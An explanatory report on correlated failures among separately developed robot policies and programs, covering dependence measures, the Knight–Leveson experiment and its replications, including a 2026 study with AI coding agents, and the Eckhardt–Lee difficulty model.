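# Whether independently trained robot policies fail independently or together

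## What it means for robot policies to fail independently

A robot policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses, and usually an instruction in words, into movements. Policies make mistakes, so engineers sometimes give a robot a second policy that another team trained, and a company with many robots may buy policies from several vendors. Both precautions assume that the policies fail in different situations, so that one can work where another fails. A second policy adds little if it fails in the same situations as the first, however well it does in its own tests.

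### Robot policies and how developers train them

At each step, a policy receives camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. It then computes an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before querying the policy again. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, represents a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a probability distribution over action chunks Aₜ given the observation oₜ. The same policy can therefore move the arm differently on two runs that start from the same observation.

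Since 2023, many developers have built robot policies from a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network trained on images and text from the web that can answer questions about a picture. They train it further until it outputs robot actions. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the original VLM is called its backbone. The further training relies mostly on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system records images and movements. Training adjusts the network until its predicted movements match the recorded ones. RT-2, the first VLA, represented movements as text tokens so that a language model could output them like words. The company Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 policy π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Developers then adapt the policy to a particular robot and its tasks, in several published cases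 with about 50 demonstrations for a new task. Some then use reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves through its own attempts.

Two policies for the same job can differ in several ways:

- The random seed. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of newly added weights and in the order of the examples. The seed fixes these choices. Changing only the seed gives a second network with the same history in every other respect.
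- The robot data, which may come from other robots, buildings and operators, or from simulation and videos of people.
- The backbone. Two VLAs may start from different VLMs. A developer may also start from a video generator, which leads to what Kadam and Parsa call a world-action model, one that predicts future images along with actions.
- The form of the action output, a central choice according to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026). Some policies emit discrete tokens, some begin with random noise and refine it into a smooth motion (diffusion and flow matching), and others compute the numbers directly.
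- The sensors, such as the number of cameras and where they sit.
- The vendor. A change of vendor usually brings several of these differences at once, but it need not, since two vendors can build on the same backbone.

Policies usually differ in several of these ways at once. Kadam and Parsa point out that a new architecture usually comes with new data, a new backbone and a new training schedule, which makes it hard to tell what produced a gain. For the same reason, it is hard to tell which difference, if any, keeps two policies from failing together.

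Some terms come from the older literature on software reliability. A version is one of several programs or policies built separately to do the same job. A situation is one input on which a version succeeds or fails, such as a cluttered shelf and a request for the blue mug. A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail in the same situation.

### Independence in numbers

Suppose policies A and B each fail in 1% of situations. Their failures are independent if B also fails in 1% of the situations where A fails. Both then fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of situations, or one in 10,000. If they instead fail in exactly the same situations, both fail in 1% of all situations, and adding the second policy doesn't help. Testing each policy separately would give the same scores in either case. For a warehouse robot that makes 1,000 picks a day, both policies would fail on the same pick about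 once every ten days if their failures were independent, and about ten times a day if they overlapped completely.

Telling the cases apart requires running both policies on the same situations and recording each outcome. Suppose a test of 1,000 situations gives the following counts, where A and B now fail more often and at different rates.

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 30 | 70 | 100 |
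| A succeeds | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Policy A fails in 10% of situations and policy B in 5%. Both fail in 30 of 1,000 situations, so their joint failure rate is 3%. Researchers who combine classifiers call this the double-fault measure, one of several measures for pairs that *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) lists.

The joint failure rate is hard to interpret on its own because it rises whenever the policies get worse, whether or not they have anything in common. The dependence ratio corrects for this by dividing the joint failure rate by the rate expected if the policies failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that the policies fail together as often as chance predicts, and 0 means that they never do. Here the individual failure rates are 10% and 5%, so independence would give a joint rate of 10% × 5% = 0.5%. The actual joint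 rate is 3%, so the ratio is 3 / 0.5 = 6, meaning that the policies fail together six times as often as independent policies would. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ratio to examine the concern that many employers' hiring algorithms might all reject the same applicant.

The conditional failure rate is a more practical measure of how often B fails when A has failed. B also fails in 30 of A's 100 failures, so the rate is 30%, which is B's overall failure rate of 5% multiplied by the dependence ratio. The rate depends on the direction, since A fails in 30 of B's 50 failures, or 60%.

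Phi (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of outcomes, with a 1 for every failure and a 0 for every success. If p and q are the two failure rates and J is the joint failure rate, then

φ = (J − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)).

For the table, phi is (0.03 − 0.005) / 0.0654, or about 0.38. Phi is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the lists are identical.

Both measures can mislead because their maximum values depend on how often the policies fail. A fails twice as often as B, so phi could not exceed 0.69 even if A failed every time B did. The dependence ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger failure rate, which is 100 for two policies that each fail 1% of the time and 2 for two that each fail half the time. A ratio of 2 means a joint failure rate of only 0.02% for the first pair, but for the second pair it means that both policies fail in exactly the same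 situations. The ratio can therefore be interpreted only alongside the failure rates.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that the versions share a flaw. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that three deployed models were all right or all wrong on the same case more often than expected under a baseline of independent failure. The researchers add that this baseline doesn't account for some cases being harder than others. Any model may fail on a blurred image, for example. The cause of coincident failures matters for finding a remedy, but all of them count when estimating how often a backup will work.

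### Voting, a backup and a mixed fleet

People put several policies to work in three quite different arrangements, and each asks something different of diversity.

In a voting system, all the versions run on every input and the majority answer is used. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces the software form of the idea to Chen and Avizienis, who proposed having several teams write programs from one specification and deciding each output by vote. If three versions each fail 1% of the time and do so independently, two or more fail together in about 0.03% of situations. If all three fail in the same situations, that rate rises to 1%, the same as for a single version.

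A vote also depends on how the versions fail. If two versions give the same wrong answer, they outvote a correct third, but if their wrong answers differ, the disagreement can be noticed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on character recognition that made this point for neural networks. The paper also describes an experimental golf cart that measured distance with a laser scanner and a stereo camera. Two versions that disagree cannot form a majority, so the cart relied more on the scanner and used the camera as a check.

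Robot arms pose a further difficulty because two policies can both be right and still disagree. One might reach around a bottle on the left and the other on the right, and the average of their paths would go through the bottle. Voting works better for outputs that a program can compare, such as "stop" or "go", than for streams of movement.

A backup takes over when the main policy has failed or is about to. The reliability literature usually covers a simple form of this. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) analyses a protection system with two channels, either of which can trigger the safe response. The system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand, so it can never fail more often than the better channel does alone. Backup is harder for robots because something must first notice the failure, and the backup must then carry on from wherever the main policy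 has left the arm and the objects. The conditional failure rate, which is how often the backup fails when the main policy fails, limits how many failures the backup can rescue. In the table, B could rescue at most 70 of A's 100 failures, compared with 95 if the two policies failed independently.

The backup can be less capable than the policy it protects. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, for example, has a computerised protection system backed up by a simpler hard-wired one. Littlewood and his co-authors argue that if testing shows the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the simple one contains any design fault, an assessor could claim a combined failure rate of one in 10 million. Multiplying the two numbers does not require assuming that the systems fail independently, because the second number is the probability that the backup has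 a fault, not the rate at which it fails. The argument only works if the backup is simple enough to have a real chance of being free of faults. A policy with billions of learned weights seems unlikely to qualify, but a simple rule that stops the arm might.

In a mixed fleet, each robot carries only one policy, but the owner buys from several vendors so that one flaw cannot stop every robot. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) compare relying on a single algorithm to farming a single crop, which an unexpected shock can wipe out. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss AI agents in general. They expect many agents to run on a few similar models and so to share failure modes, and they list diversifying the models as one possible remedy.

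Suppose each vendor has a 1% chance in a given year of a flaw that halts all its robots. A fleet from one vendor then has a 1% chance of stopping entirely, while a fleet split evenly between two independent vendors has a 0.01% chance of stopping entirely and an almost 2% chance of losing half its robots. The expected number of halted robots is the same either way. Diversity makes total stoppages rarer but partial ones more common, which is a good trade for a hospital that needs some of its robots working at all times. The failures that matter here affect many robots at once, such as a faulty update or a change of season that alters the light. A fleet can tolerate both vendors' robots occasionally dropping a slippery bottle, but not a single update that halts them all.

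### Broken parts and design faults

Installing two identical units is a reasonable defence against parts that wear out or break. A gyroscope fails because of the heat and vibration it has been exposed to, and a second one with a different history will probably still be running. Duplication doesn't protect against a design mistake, because every copy contains the mistake and the same input triggers it in all of them.

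The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the standard example. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and motion. One was active and the other was a backup, with identical hardware and software. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, it tried to convert a number that was too large for the new format. The software had no protection against this error, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active one stopped almost immediately afterwards. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

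Both units were working when they switched themselves off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, which a backup can handle. ESA's announcement of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), attributes the failure to specification and design errors in the software.

Running the same policy on a second computer protects a robot against a dead processor but not against the policy's mistakes. Policies that start from random noise are a slight exception. They may act differently on a second try, so a copy or a retry will sometimes succeed where the first attempt failed. Both attempts still draw on the same learned distribution, so a second one will seldom help when that distribution puts nearly all its probability on wrong actions.

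### Independent development and independent failure

The obvious way to address design faults is to have a different team build the second version. "Independent" can then refer to either development or failure. Development is independent when the teams have no contact and share no work, which anyone can check by looking at how the project was organised. Failure is independent when the finished versions satisfy the multiplication rule above, and checking this requires testing them on the same situations.

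Littlewood and colleagues trace how a manager's decision to separate teams or impose different methods affects failures. The decision makes the development processes differ, the processes shape the versions, and each version then fails in some situations and not in others. Differences can be lost at any of these steps. Two robotics companies might use different networks and training code but both record their demonstrations in tidy, well-lit rooms, so that both policies fail in a dark and cluttered one, even if the companies never had any contact. Separate software teams also tend to read an ambiguous specification the same way, which *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists among the sources of correlated failures. Failures can also coincide because some situations are harder than others for nearly everyone who attempts them.

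In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the first large test of the assumption that separate teams produce separate failures. They found that independently written programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude that nobody may assume independent failures even after "strictly independent" development. They say the same of channels with different sensors, such as a reactor protection system in which one channel responds to temperature and the other to pressure. They still think that diversity generally improves reliability, and that deliberately different methods could in principle reduce the correlation between failures to zero or below. But they argue that nobody can tell how much diversity has improved a given pair's reliability without extensively testing the two together.

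Unlike the programmers of the 1980s, robot developers who have never met may download the same backbone and the same demonstrations. Bommasani and colleagues tested such sharing in classifiers and found that shared training data reliably raised the dependence ratio, while the effect of a shared pretrained model varied with how developers had adapted it. The rest of this report is about how far independent development, complete or partial, leads to independent failure.

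## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition with AI coding agents

By the mid-1980s, some engineers used separately written programs in safety-critical systems. The Airbus A310 ran two of them to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways turned signals red around Gothenburg when two programs disagreed. Other engineers hoped that running several versions would reduce the testing needed. Both uses assumed that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input. Earlier experiments had either relied on this assumption or served other purposes. Knight and Leveson tested it statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

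### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from the same specification, originally from an aerospace company, for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Another research group had already used the specification and found ambiguities in it, so Knight and Leveson could correct these before the experiment began.

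The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any textbook. Each program then had to pass an entry test of 200 random cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and only the last was the launch decision. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of the 241 results differed from the 28th program's. Knight and Leveson equate the million inputs with about 20 years of use, assuming that a real system would meet one such unusual radar event every ten minutes.

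Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst succeeded on more than 99% of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two.

### The test for independence

Some coincident failures would occur by chance, so the question is how many to expect. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the individual programs. If they fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

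P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The remainder, P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more fail. For n inputs, independence therefore predicts nP₂₊ coincident failures. If K is the number that actually occurred, the z-statistic expresses the gap between the two in standard deviations:

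z = (K − nP₂₊) / √(nP₂₊(1 − P₂₊)).

The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming*, which compares the 1986 and 2026 results, gives the expected number as 127. The standard deviation is then about 11, so the actual number, 1,255, is about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson report a z of 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. The test relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for very rare events, but the gap is too wide for this to affect the conclusion.

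A large z is strong evidence that the failures are dependent, but it doesn't measure how dependent they are. With ten times as many inputs and the same rates, z would be about three times as large, although the programs would be no more alike. The ratio of actual to expected coincident failures, here about ten, doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

Pairs of programs also differed widely, which the ratio for the whole group does not show. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. Program 20 succeeded on 99.9% of all inputs, but as a backup it would not have corrected any of program 8's failures. Program 22 failed most often of the 27, yet it and program 6 failed together on only 15 inputs, close to the 11 expected if their failures were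 independent.

### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, as the specification required. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree when the angles are nearly equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two programs fail on the same input only eight times.

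Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37. The first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

So the same mistake can cause failures that barely overlap or overlap completely, depending on the surrounding code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also found apparently different mistakes that made programs fail on the same inputs. They concluded that some inputs are difficult for several parts of the solution at once, an idea close to the model in the next section. They also thought that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures.

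Knight and Leveson blamed the shared mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic, which they thought a clearer specification would not have filled. They also suggested that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one program but leave the shared ones, because those are harder to notice.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph repeatedly criticized the experiment. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

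The critics mainly complained that the students had worked casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published description of the method, and that nobody had run a controlled experiment to show that a stricter process reduces coincident failures. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments, although Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly's test cases might have been unusually hard.

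Avizienis and Lyu also cited their own UCLA experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical. But programs can fail together without having identical faults, as the cosine mistake shows. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence.

Joseph raised a better objection, that when most of the programs fail, the system produces a wrong output only if their wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system meant to keep working has still failed if it has no answer. Joseph's objection holds for a system that can safely stop, as the A310's flaps could by disconnecting, but not for a controller that must act at every moment. In any case, a second analysis with a separate vote on each of the 241 results found the same failures as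 before.

The critics also argued that a six-page specification left little room for diversity compared with their own 64-page one. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document left programmers less freedom because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values. The critics objected to the use of students too, but the UCLA experiments had also used them. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.

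The evidence is still limited because the programs were only a few hundred lines long and solved a single problem. Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that these programs did not fail independently, so calculations that assume independence may overestimate reliability. They did not claim that N-version programming doesn't work.

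### NASA's experiment and a repetition in Hong Kong

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985, and both Knight and Kelly took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analysed 20 programs, which 60 programmers at four universities had written and certified. Each program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on four triangular faces, and must recognise and ignore sensors that have failed. The programs were tested far more than those of 1986 before the experiment, including on nearly 1,200 certification cases. They then ran on more than 900,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the NASA team reached the same conclusion about independence as they had.

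The specification caused more trouble this time. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reproduces over 200 of the programmers' questions about it. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* lists 61 faults, and only seven of them affected several programs in similar ways. Most of the seven were trivial to detect, though they could affect as many as 14 programs. The two that were hard to detect both came from ambiguous passages in the specification.

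*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) examined how such failures arose in the code. To find a bad sensor, the software compares six pairs of faces, and a fault on one face should make the three comparisons that involve it fail. Five programs from three universities mishandled inputs on which four comparisons failed, a case their programmers had apparently not expected, but the code went wrong in different ways. One program treated four failures like five or six and shut the system down. Another counted every failed comparison twice and had no rule for a total of eight. A third stopped its search too early, so it failed in only three of the 15 possible arrangements of four failed comparisons. A reviewer who compared the code line by line might well have judged these programs diverse.

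Seventeen years after the NASA project, 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same software from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that only four of the 34 programs failed on any of 100,000 test inputs. Two programs failed together on 57 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, about 63 joint failures would be expected (a calculation from the paper's figures), so overall there were no more joint failures than independence predicts.

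This is the best evidence for the critics, though it rests on very few programs. All 57 coincident failures involve the same program, which Cai and colleagues describe as the worst of the 34. The teams also made shared mistakes during development. Four forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake that 11 of NASA's 20 teams had also made. The acceptance tests caught such mistakes before the final trial, which suggests that a debugged specification and heavy testing can remove much of the overlap when tests can reveal the shared mistakes.

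### The same specification for coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper by Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. A coding agent is a language model inside a tool that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. The researchers used 23 models across five such tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each combination for a program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, making 69 attempts in total. Every agent received the original specification and 15 worked examples, with no hint about which algorithm to use.

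Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the entry test of 200 cases. Of the rest, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave incorrect results. The 48 programs then ran on one million random inputs, with failure defined as in 1986. Of these, 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20).

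The correlation phi is defined only for the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once. In 121 of them phi was exactly 1, meaning both programs failed on the same inputs. Using different tools reduced this overlap only a little. The failure lists were identical for 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). Using different languages helped no more, with identical lists in 81 of 146 pairs (55%).

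Most of this came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right approach is to find the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the minimum enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, but the circumcircle can be much larger, so a program that uses it can report that the points don't fit when they do. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several tools, although none of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed.

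The programs that failed with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different problem, similar to the cosine mistake of 1986. They measured an angle from the other side, which the specification allowed. The two measurements are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus trace most of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. That explanation fits the angle failures better than the circle failures, because an agent can read the text about circles correctly and still get the geometry wrong.

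### What voting gained

The researchers also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. A group fails on an input when at least two of its members fail on it. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469.

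Independence would have given much more. The following calculation uses the published rates and does not appear in the paper. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, which between them should produce about 115.36 joint failures if they are independent. A group of three contains three pairs, so its expected number of failures is

115.36 / 1,128 × 3 ≈ 0.3.

The actual average of 131 is more than 400 times as high.

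The published totals also fit a simple pattern of concentrated overlap, in which 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and one other pair fails together on ten more. This pattern gives exactly the 429 coincident failures, the 11,844 groups without a failure and the average of 131. In effect, a group of three failed if at least two of its members had the shared bug, and voting could not correct the error.

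Much of the drop from 387 to 131 is due to the single worst program, which accounts for 218 of the 387. Two better programs can nearly always outvote it. Without it, the same calculation gives averages of 173 for one program and 123 for three, a much smaller improvement.

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculates the corresponding average for groups of three student programs as about 37 failures per million inputs. The table compares the two experiments, and its last row repeats the calculation above for both.

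| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of three voting programs | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent (calculated) | 1.1 | 0.3 |

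The agents wrote better programs than the students did, but their programs made worse voting groups. Voting cut the students' failures to about a nineteenth and the agents' to about a third. The number of inputs on which two or more programs failed doesn't show this difference. It was 3.7 times the number expected under independence for the agents and about ten times for the students, which makes the agents' programs look closer to independent. But that count treats an input the same whether two programs fail on it or 18. In the 1986 experiment with students, no more than eight programs failed on any one input.

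The result comes from one specification, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program. In a second run, the circumcircle mistake might have appeared in a different set of programs.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026) used many more problems. Twelve language models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The study excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for most models. It also discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, a screening step similar to the 1986 entry test.

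They then compared the programs in pairs. Shared failures exceeded the number predicted for independent programs by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Some of this excess may come from tests that are hard for any model.

The researchers measured the benefit of voting by dividing the improvement it brought by the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the full benefit and 0 means none. They calculated improvement from the share of cases in which a program or group passed every test for a problem. This share rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The ratio was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five.

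Groups from a single model did much worse, at 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five, compared with 0.44 for groups from different models. Mixing programming languages helped less, raising the figure for three programs from 0.37 to 0.44. Varying the prompts made little difference, even though one of the three styles asked for unconventional solutions. The best combination, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 for groups of three.

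A group can achieve a high share of the possible gain and still be less reliable than a single model. The most reliable pair of models passed every test in 97% of cases, while GPT-OSS alone did so in 98%. A vote can be less reliable than its best member because the other two can outvote it when they make the same mistake.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, where the layout of values on a grid determined the answer, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of them relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout, so they shared the same underlying flaw. Their failures looked diverse on those tests, but other inputs might have made them all fail together.

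None of the twelve models was among the largest of its time. The failures of the strongest ones overlapped less with the others', so current models could fail more independently. The researchers regard contest problems as a best case for independence, because the problems are short and precisely worded and leave little to misread.

### Several versions or one good one

Developing several versions of a program may be worth the cost even if their failures are dependent. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) compared three programs of ordinary quality with one program that received all the effort. Voting among the ordinary programs removes many failures despite the dependence, and Hatton argued that it removes more than the best development methods can remove from a single program. He concluded that running separate versions in parallel is well ahead of the state of the art,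 especially where failures are expensive, and he expected its advantage to grow as the required reliability rises.

Littlewood and colleagues checked that last step against the data, and their results on the whole support Hatton. They removed the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process, and each time compared the average single program with the average group of three. Before any removals, voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of 19. The factor fell to 7 after the four worst programs were removed, then rose, with some reversals, to 92 after 15 removals.

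In the NASA data, however, voting helped less when single programs failed less often. The researchers compared different sensor states, which made the task easier or harder. In a state where single programs failed on 0.64% of inputs, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 64, but where they failed on only 0.004%, it cut the rate by a factor of two. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was meant to test how reliability affects the gain from voting. Their own modelling allowed for both trends, so their objection is to Hatton's general rule.

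Lui Sha made a different argument in 2001, according to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009). A project has a fixed amount of time and money, so each extra version leaves less for the others. Sha compared one program that gets the whole budget with three that share it, and the single program was almost always more reliable.

Coding agents weaken Sha's argument, because another program now costs very little. The harder problem is knowing which program to trust. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had 27 flawless programs to choose from, but the faulty ones had passed the same entry test. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random cases about 92% of the time, and it would take roughly 7,000 cases to have a 95% chance of catching it. A vote will do better on average than a single program, unless the developer can run enough tests to pick a good one.

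The most demanding uses require failure rates too low to confirm by testing. Aviation regulators in the United States, for example, expect critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

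## Why separately developed versions fail together

The students of 1986 and the coding agents of 2026 worked separately, yet their programs failed on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) gave a mathematical explanation before Knight and Leveson published their results. It showed that if some situations are harder than others, versions will fail together more often than they would by chance, even when the teams have no contact. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the model to versions built by different methods, which in theory can fail together less often than they would by chance.

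### The Eckhardt–Lee model

The model treats development as a random draw from all the programs that the process might produce, each with a probability. Before a team starts, nobody knows exactly which program it will write or which faults the program will contain, but the specification, the methods and the choice of staff make some programs more likely than others. Two teams that work separately make two independent draws from the same population of programs.

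The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn at random from the population fails in situation x. If 30% of the teams that might get the job would write a program that fails in x, then θ(x) = 0.3. θ(x) depends on the development process as well as the situation, because a different process makes different programs likely.

Situations also arise at random, and Q(x) is the probability that the next one is x. The average failure rate of a version is then the average difficulty:

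E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x).

Now draw two versions and run both in the same situation x. Because the draws are independent, the probability that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Within this one situation, independent development does lead to independent failure. But a robot's owner doesn't know which situation will come next, so the joint failure rate is an average over all of them:

E[θ²] = Σ Q(x) θ(x)².

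The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that definition gives the main result:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate if the versions failed independently. The variance of the difficulty adds to this rate. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

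Versions can fail independently in each situation and still fail together more often overall than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent overall. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one is evidence that the condition favours tails, which makes a tail on the other more likely.

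In the same way, a failure is evidence that the situation is hard. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, write the chance that one version fails, given that the other has failed, as

E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

This is the conditional failure rate, and it is higher than E[θ] whenever difficulty varies.

### Two policies from the same process

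Suppose a developer trains policies to pick objects from shelves. In 90% of scenes θ is 0.01, so one policy in a hundred would fail. In the other 10%, where the light is poor or the object is made of glass, θ is 0.5. The average policy fails in

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

or 5.9% of scenes. If two such policies failed independently, both would fail in 0.059² = 0.35% of scenes. According to the model, both fail in

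0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251,

or 2.5% of scenes, about seven times as many. Almost all of these joint failures happen in the hard scenes. When one policy fails, the chance that the scene is a hard one rises from 10% to 85%, and the chance that the other policy fails rises from 5.9% to 43%. The backup can still rescue more than half of the failures, but a buyer who assumed independence would expect it to rescue 94%.

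More training on easy scenes would barely change the joint failure rate. If θ fell from 0.01 to 0.001 in the easy scenes, the average policy would fail in 5.1% of scenes instead of 5.9%, but two policies would still both fail in 2.5%. The dependence ratio would rise from about 7 to nearly 10, even though the policies had improved and were no more alike in the hard scenes.

The ratio also depends on where the robot works. In a warehouse where 30% of scenes are hard, the same two policies would both fail in 7.5% of scenes, and the dependence ratio would be 3. Where only 1% of scenes are hard, both would fail in 0.26%, and the ratio would be about 12. A ratio measured in a laboratory therefore doesn't apply to a site with a different mix of scenes, even if the policies stay the same.

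Failures can be dependent even when no situation is very hard. Eckhardt and Lee consider a population of programs in which no input makes more than 10% of the versions fail, and about 99% of inputs make none fail. The average version fails on 0.02% of inputs. By their figures, two versions would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because the few failures are concentrated on about 1% of inputs.

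The effect grows as more versions vote. In that population, a vote among five versions is about 100 times as reliable as a single version, but it would be more than 100,000 times as reliable if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions instead of five.

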